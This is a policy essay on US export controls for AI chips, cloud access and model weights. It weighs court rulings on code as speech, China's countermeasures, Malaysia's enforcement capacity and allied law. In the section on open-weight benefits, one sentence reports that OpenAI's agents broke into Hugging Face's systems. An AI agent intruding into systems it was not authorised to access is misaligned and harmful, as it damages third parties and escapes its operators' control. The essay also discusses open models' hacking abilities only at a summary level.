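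As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, but officials told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three federal appeal judges ruled in his favour. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They found that the system gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not provide for adequate court review. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before that happened, so the ruling is not a binding precedent.

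Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. Officials told him he could export a printed book chapter containing the code without a licence, but not the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. It also recognised that code does things as well as expressing ideas. The government can regulate what code does if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary.

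The dispute over gun files went differently. In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted designs for a 3D-printable pistol, and the State Department told it to take them down. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. It reasoned that waiting would harm the company only temporarily, while publication would be permanent. In 2020, after more lawsuits and a settlement, the government moved many firearms to the EAR and added an exception to section 734.7. Under the eCFR text, a file posted online remains controlled if it is ready to load into a machine that makes a firearm or its frame.

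Model weights resemble the gun files in that few people read them to learn the developer's ideas, a computer can use them immediately, and publishing them is irreversible. However, general-purpose models have many lawful uses, so banning their weights would restrict much more harmless activity than banning files for making guns. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work, which gives developers some basis for arguing that weights communicate information.

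In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. *Bernstein* suggests that these protections would be clear standards, a deadline for officials and prompt court review. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June, with no published criteria and no end date, would be hard to defend under that approach.

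A notification rule would be easier to defend. Section 734.7 already treats encryption as a special case, and developers of some encryption software must email the government before their published code falls outside the EAR. A similar rule could require developers of powerful models to send officials their test results before releasing the models. This would give the government time to warn software companies, but it would not let officials stop the release.

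### Foreign development as a legal test

When officials identify emerging technologies to control under ECRA, they must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control might affect development in the United States, and how well it would limit the technology's spread. The statute also states that unilateral controls are generally less effective when the item is widely available from foreign sources. But officials only have to consider these points, so they can still impose a control when a foreign equivalent exists.

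An older part of the EAR, Part 768, gives a more precise test of "foreign availability". The foreign item must be of comparable quality, the destination must be able to get it from a non-US source, and there must be enough of it to make the American control ineffective. A model's weights easily meet the last two conditions once someone posts them online, because anyone can copy them without limit. The test therefore depends on whether the foreign model is comparable in quality, and the answer can change within months.

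A finding that no foreign model can do something needs frequent review. In July 2026, for example, officials could have pointed out that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in the Chrome test. By October, GLM-5.3 was producing working attacks on Firefox. The tests used different software, so these results do not establish a three-month gap.

The test also affects the free-speech question. If a court applied the standard in *Junger*, the government would have to show that its rule actually served national security. That would be difficult if the rule stopped an American company from publishing a model while an equally capable Chinese model remained available. The government's case would be strongest for an American model well ahead of any published alternative.

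### China's own export controls

The United States has little power to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but the Chinese government might. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of export controls, 23 of them related to AI. The proposed thresholds for models include 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. The controls would not cover access through an API, website or app.

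It is not yet clear how China's new export rules would treat published weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters immediately had to register transfers of the listed technologies, including licensing them to foreigners. An open licence lets anyone abroad use the weights, so it might count as a transfer. Two months earlier, Webster wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

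If China restricted its best open models, foreign criminals would have fewer substitutes for American ones, so American controls on access would be more effective. Chinese military laboratories could presumably still get the models at home, and anyone who had already downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would still have them.

### The case for leaving open weights uncontrolled

Open weights have benefits that a control would put at risk. A hospital can run a model on its own servers without sending patient data to the developer, a company can adapt it to a specialised task, and neither has to worry that the developer will withdraw it. Open-weight models are also cheap. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 about $15.

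Cyber defenders also use open models. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The Manhattan Institute adds that developers who want an open model increasingly start with a Chinese one, partly because American companies release theirs unpredictably. Controlling American weights would make this worse and would not stop criminals from using Chinese models. The institute instead proposes that laboratories could cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agreed to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The White House also seems to have little interest in restrictions. Its voluntary review of frontier models apparently leaves out open-weight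 ones, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

These arguments are convincing for models that add little to what people can already download, but weaker when a developer is about to release the first downloadable model with a dangerous ability. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

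Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is too short for most companies to find and fix their flaws, but a government could require a longer delay for models that score above a set level in hacking tests. Such a rule would belong in domestic safety law, since criminals at home and abroad get access to published weights at the same time.

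## Costs, retaliation and the need for allies

Premise 5 requires an export control to prevent more harm than it causes. That harm includes lost sales, retaliation and damaged relations with governments whose help the United States needs for enforcement. Its size depends heavily on the control's aim. At $3 per chip-hour, a cloud company that turns away a weapons laboratory wanting 64 H100s loses about $1.7 million a year. Turning away every Chinese company that rents a large cluster could cost the industry thousands of times as much.

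### Whether earlier chip controls slowed China

The benefit of slowing a rival is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without the chip controls of October 2022. Some evidence suggests that the controls hurt the industry. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but China's large-scale renting and smuggling of foreign chips also points to a shortage at home.

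Other evidence suggests that the controls pushed China to invest more. China's state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The largest increase followed the controls, but the fund grew by almost half between 2014 and 2019, so China was already pursuing self-sufficiency before them.

The effect on American companies is easier to study. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, followed American suppliers after their Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell. They also dropped some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the report found no sign that they made up for this with new business at home or in friendly countries.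 The report covers controls on many industries, so it does not show what the AI chip rules cost, and it does not measure security gains for the United States.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes from the Cold War that export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's technological progress without preventing it. It cites DeepSeek as a sign that China can adapt too, but DeepSeek had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans, so it is a poor test of whether China can do without them.

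The November 2026 rule may be a better test. Tencent and Alibaba rent chips abroad, while DeepSeek has trained inside China. If Tencent and Alibaba fall behind DeepSeek after their data centres' licences become due in February, the rule is a likely cause. We would learn little from the comparison if BIS granted most of the licences or if the two companies rented chips in Virginia instead.

### Lost revenue and lost customers

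ChinaTalk estimated, for illustration, that Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in large clusters in November. At $1 to $3 per chip-hour, a year's rent would be roughly $10 billion to $32 billion. The loss from controls should be smaller, because some customers will get licences and other customers will rent part of the freed capacity. Much of the rent goes to Asian data-centre owners, so American companies would lose mainly future chip sales.

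A sudden export control can leave a company with stock it can't sell. When BIS required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to The National Law Review. The government reversed its position three months later.

The bank CIMB estimated that the November rule could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This worst case assumes that data centres face six months of disruption and that a quarter of the construction under way is postponed. The loss would be noticeable but modest in an economy that grew 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of that year, so a longer disruption could cost much more.

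Some analysts expect the cost of checking customers to push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. Tan reports this concern but adds that China has few AI chips to export. In late 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by American Action Forum. A large shift to Chinese chips is therefore still conjecture. It would become more likely if Chinese factories supply most of their home market by 2028, as UBS forecasts.

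Supporters of controls reply that a Chinese laboratory that trains on rented American chips can take customers from American model developers, so revenue for Nvidia may come at OpenAI's expense. Nobody has published an estimate of the net effect. Congress could limit the revenue lost to controls by passing the narrow Senate version of the remote access bill, or IAPS's slightly broader one, instead of the House text.

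### Retaliation through minerals

China has responded to American export controls by restricting materials that American manufacturers need. The table combines accounts from Tan and from VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

| Date | American action | Chinese action |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Wider limits on chip technology and equipment | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
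| April 2025 | Tariffs on imports from around the world | Export controls on seven rare earths |
| Autumn 2025 | Export controls extended to majority-owned subsidiaries; high tariffs | Much broader controls on rare earths |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Threat of countermeasures, but the minerals ban stays suspended |

The autumn 2025 exchange shows that retaliation can work. In a one-year truce, the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries and China suspended its new restrictions. Tariffs were also part of the dispute, so it is unclear how strongly China would have retaliated against the export controls alone.

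China's power to retaliate varies by material. It makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but mines only 36 per cent of the world's antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Tan puts China's share of magnet manufacturing, which American defence companies depend on, at 93 per cent.

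On 17 November 2026, the day after the Commerce Department released the remote access rule, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later, the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January. Before that decision, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero had said that officials in Beijing had reason to show restraint because they see the American government as divided and have an incentive to keep President Trump on their side, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

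China could still retaliate against the rule. The wider truce, including the pause on the new rare-earth controls, ends on 10 January, and data centres with large Chinese customers need licences by 17 February. China can wait to see whether the United States extends the truce and how strictly BIS handles the licence applications before deciding whether to retaliate.

Supporters can reply that giving in to such threats would let China veto any American control, and that the United States can find other suppliers. Trump promoted minerals deals with India, Australia and Japan on the day of China's warning. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so these deals offer little protection in early 2027. A control limited to weapons laboratories might provoke a milder response than one aimed at China's largest companies, but no one has tried one on its own.

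### Intelligence and leverage

Refusing foreign cloud customers could deprive the US government of intelligence. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. If a Chinese laboratory trains its models on an American provider's machines, intelligence agencies might learn what it is building.

How much American agencies have learned this way is secret, so the value of this argument is conjecture. The argument applies mainly to American providers, which some Chinese companies already avoid to keep those agencies from seeing their activity. If the November rule pushes some of these companies to use data centers in Virginia, the agencies could end up seeing more.

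A second argument for restraint is that the United States can use a cloud restriction as leverage only once. Tan describes the restriction as a way to quickly reduce China's computing power in an emergency. Using it early would gain little and would give China a reason to build its own supply before the emergency comes.

The history of chip sales only partly supports this. The United States restricted the H20, allowed it again within months and later opened a route for the more powerful H200, so officials can clearly use such controls as leverage more than once. But each use seems to have made the next less effective, as China showed little enthusiasm for the offer of H200s and told its companies to use more domestic chips.

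If Chinese factories do supply most of the country's AI chips by 2028, a restriction saved for 2029 might give the US very little leverage. Tan also describes a middle course, in which Congress gives BIS authority over remote access and officials use the possibility of a rule as a bargaining tool. BIS gave up most of that option when it issued the November rule, although it can still bargain over individual licences.

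### How other governments responded

The best-known foreign objection to the June directive concerned how suddenly it took effect. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron had lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The National Law Review, he warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them.

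A government could accept that Fable 5 was dangerous and still share Macron's concern, which notice and guarantees would address. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) suggests an agreement that sets out the criteria for which models allies can use, when the United States may restrict access, and protections against abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies would adopt common cybersecurity standards and check end users.

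China objected to the substance of the November rule, so more notice would not have answered its complaint. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law to dealings between China and other countries.

The rule's timing raised doubts about how settled American policy is. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the timing to the scandal that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign days earlier. Nvidia reinstated the chief executive on 23 November. But the House had voted for similar powers in January, so the idea can't have surprised many governments.

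Malaysia, which has more to lose than its neighbours, accepted the rule. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington clarified the requirements. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips against American rules.

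### What Malaysia can see

On 12 November, four days before the Commerce Department released its rule, Johari had announced a plan for a law to monitor data centres, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports. Malaysia was already under scrutiny over smuggling. The law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and their imports of AI chips, but only those chips subject to American export controls.

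These figures would help officials find missing chips but would not show who was renting the ones in use. If a company imported 10,000 H100s but its building drew enough power for only 4,000, an inspector would know to ask where the other 6,000 were.

Malaysia's trade ministry did not have data-centre operators' details about their customers in China but was starting to collect them, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Most operators had promised their clients confidentiality, and some only provide the building, power and cooling, so they may not know who uses the computers. The government expects to introduce its data-centre bill in parliament in 2027, which leaves little or no time before the American licence deadline in February.

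Premise 4, that governments can enforce controls on what they supply, is therefore weak in Malaysia for now. BIS can threaten to cut off a data centre's future chips, but it depends on local officials to enter the building, examine company records and investigate a false customer. A government that resents the rule could delay all of this without openly refusing.

### Sovereign AI

Governments that worry about losing access can build "sovereign AI", which generally means national systems they control themselves. Interest in this began well before June. In February, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Another CNAS article that month (2026) argued that countries were hedging against changes in American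 rules. The directive was a vivid example of such a change, but it can't have caused projects already under way.

CNAS researchers compiled an index of 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of those researchers, describes the 50 that involve language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 17 start from scratch, 19 adapt an existing open-weight model, and four do both.

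More than half of those 40 projects therefore rely at least partly on someone else's model. The National Law Review reports that more than a third of the sovereign projects built on open models use American ones. The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to Qwen. The Review concludes that countries with such projects are still choosing between American and Chinese AI.

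That conclusion is too strong when applied to the danger Macron described. Nobody can switch off a copy of Qwen that Singapore has already downloaded, but Singapore would still depend on Alibaba for the next version and on foreign chips to run either one. An essay in Lawfare compares China's free models to the subsidised telecoms equipment it once supplied to countries such as Ethiopia, which needed years to regain bargaining power over its own network.

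### What allied law covers

The use of American chips abroad extends the reach of American law, but not everywhere. If the supplier is foreign, controlling model weights or cloud services requires other countries' laws. No American ally appears to have a control aimed at rented computing power or the weights of general-purpose models.

| Law | Renting chips to foreigners | Sending unpublished weights abroad |
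|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence for chips at foreign data centres above the November limit; weapons and military-intelligence controls | Licence for certain recipients and uses |
| European Union | No specific control | Not listed; licence for certain weapons and military uses |
| United Kingdom | No specific control | Not listed; licence for certain weapons and military uses, including military use in China |
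| China (October 2026 draft) | No specific control on rentals | Licence for some models above set thresholds |

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation treats electronic transmission as an export, including making controlled software or technology available to someone outside the EU. The regulation could easily cover model weights if they were on its control list. It also controls technical assistance for weapons programmes, but that provision concerns help with listed items, so it does not fit an ordinary chip rental well.

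Britain's Export Control Order 2008 also covers electronic transfers. Under government guidance on cloud storage, the locations of the sender and intended recipient matter, not the server's. As in the EU, these rules help only when the information itself is controlled.

China's draft goes further on model weights than any of these. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), running a covered model on machines overseas would count as an export, though a company using its own foreign data centre might get a licence automatically. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

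Suppose a Chinese surveillance-drone maker on the American Entity List asks a developer in San Francisco for the weights of a closed model, which it wants to adapt for reconnaissance. The developer needs a licence, and BIS refuses to grant one. The drone maker then asks a developer in Paris for the weights of a similar model trained on Nvidia chips.

Until November, the rule behind ECCN 4E091 could have brought the French weights under American law because of those chips, if the training run was large enough, but that rule is no longer in force. The weights are not on the EU list, which applies in France. The EU's control on military uses covers only countries under certain formal embargoes, and its 1989 arms embargo on China probably does not count because it is a political declaration. The drone maker could therefore buy weights from a seller in Paris but not from one in San Francisco.

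Britain might be able to stop a developer from exporting model weights to China. It extended its military end-use control to China in 2022, so officials could inform the developer that it needed a licence. France could adopt a national control for reasons of public security. But most dual-use items move freely within the EU, so a French developer might export the weights from an office in Germany unless German officials also acted.

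### What a shared control would require

The obvious forum for a shared control is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items. Members include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and most of the EU. They decide by consensus, so Russia, which is also a member, can block any addition. China, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not members.

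Even if governments agreed on a list, each would still make its own licensing decisions. Wassenaar members tell each other about certain refusals. A member may approve a sale that another refused in the past three years, but it is supposed to report doing so. During the Cold War, Wassenaar's predecessor, CoCom, let each member veto sales to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, still sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines in the early 1980s under false descriptions.

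Smaller groups can act without Russia. In 2024 Britain, France, Japan and others adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools. BIS then let many of these items go without a licence to countries with matching rules. The same approach could work for weights or cloud services if the group agreed on three things:

- which models and services to cover, and which customers or uses to refuse;
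- how to share refusals and suspicions about shell companies;
- who would inspect providers and punish violations.

Malaysia and the other countries that host the data centres would have to take part, and would want something in return. An exemption from the November licence requirement would be valuable to Malaysian companies, and a promise not to withdraw models abruptly would address Macron's concern. But such promises are hard to rely on after a year in which American policy changed so often.

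The aim of the control would also affect which countries joined. Wassenaar's founding document says the arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states. That conflicts with a rule that classifies customers by whether they are headquartered in China, and many countries that trade with both powers would hesitate to help slow one of them. Denying access to a group that wants a biological weapon is much less contentious. China itself cited attacks by non-state actors as a reason for its draft controls. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, already requires every country to have export controls that help keep weapons of mass destruction from such groups, although it does not mention rented computing power or model weights.
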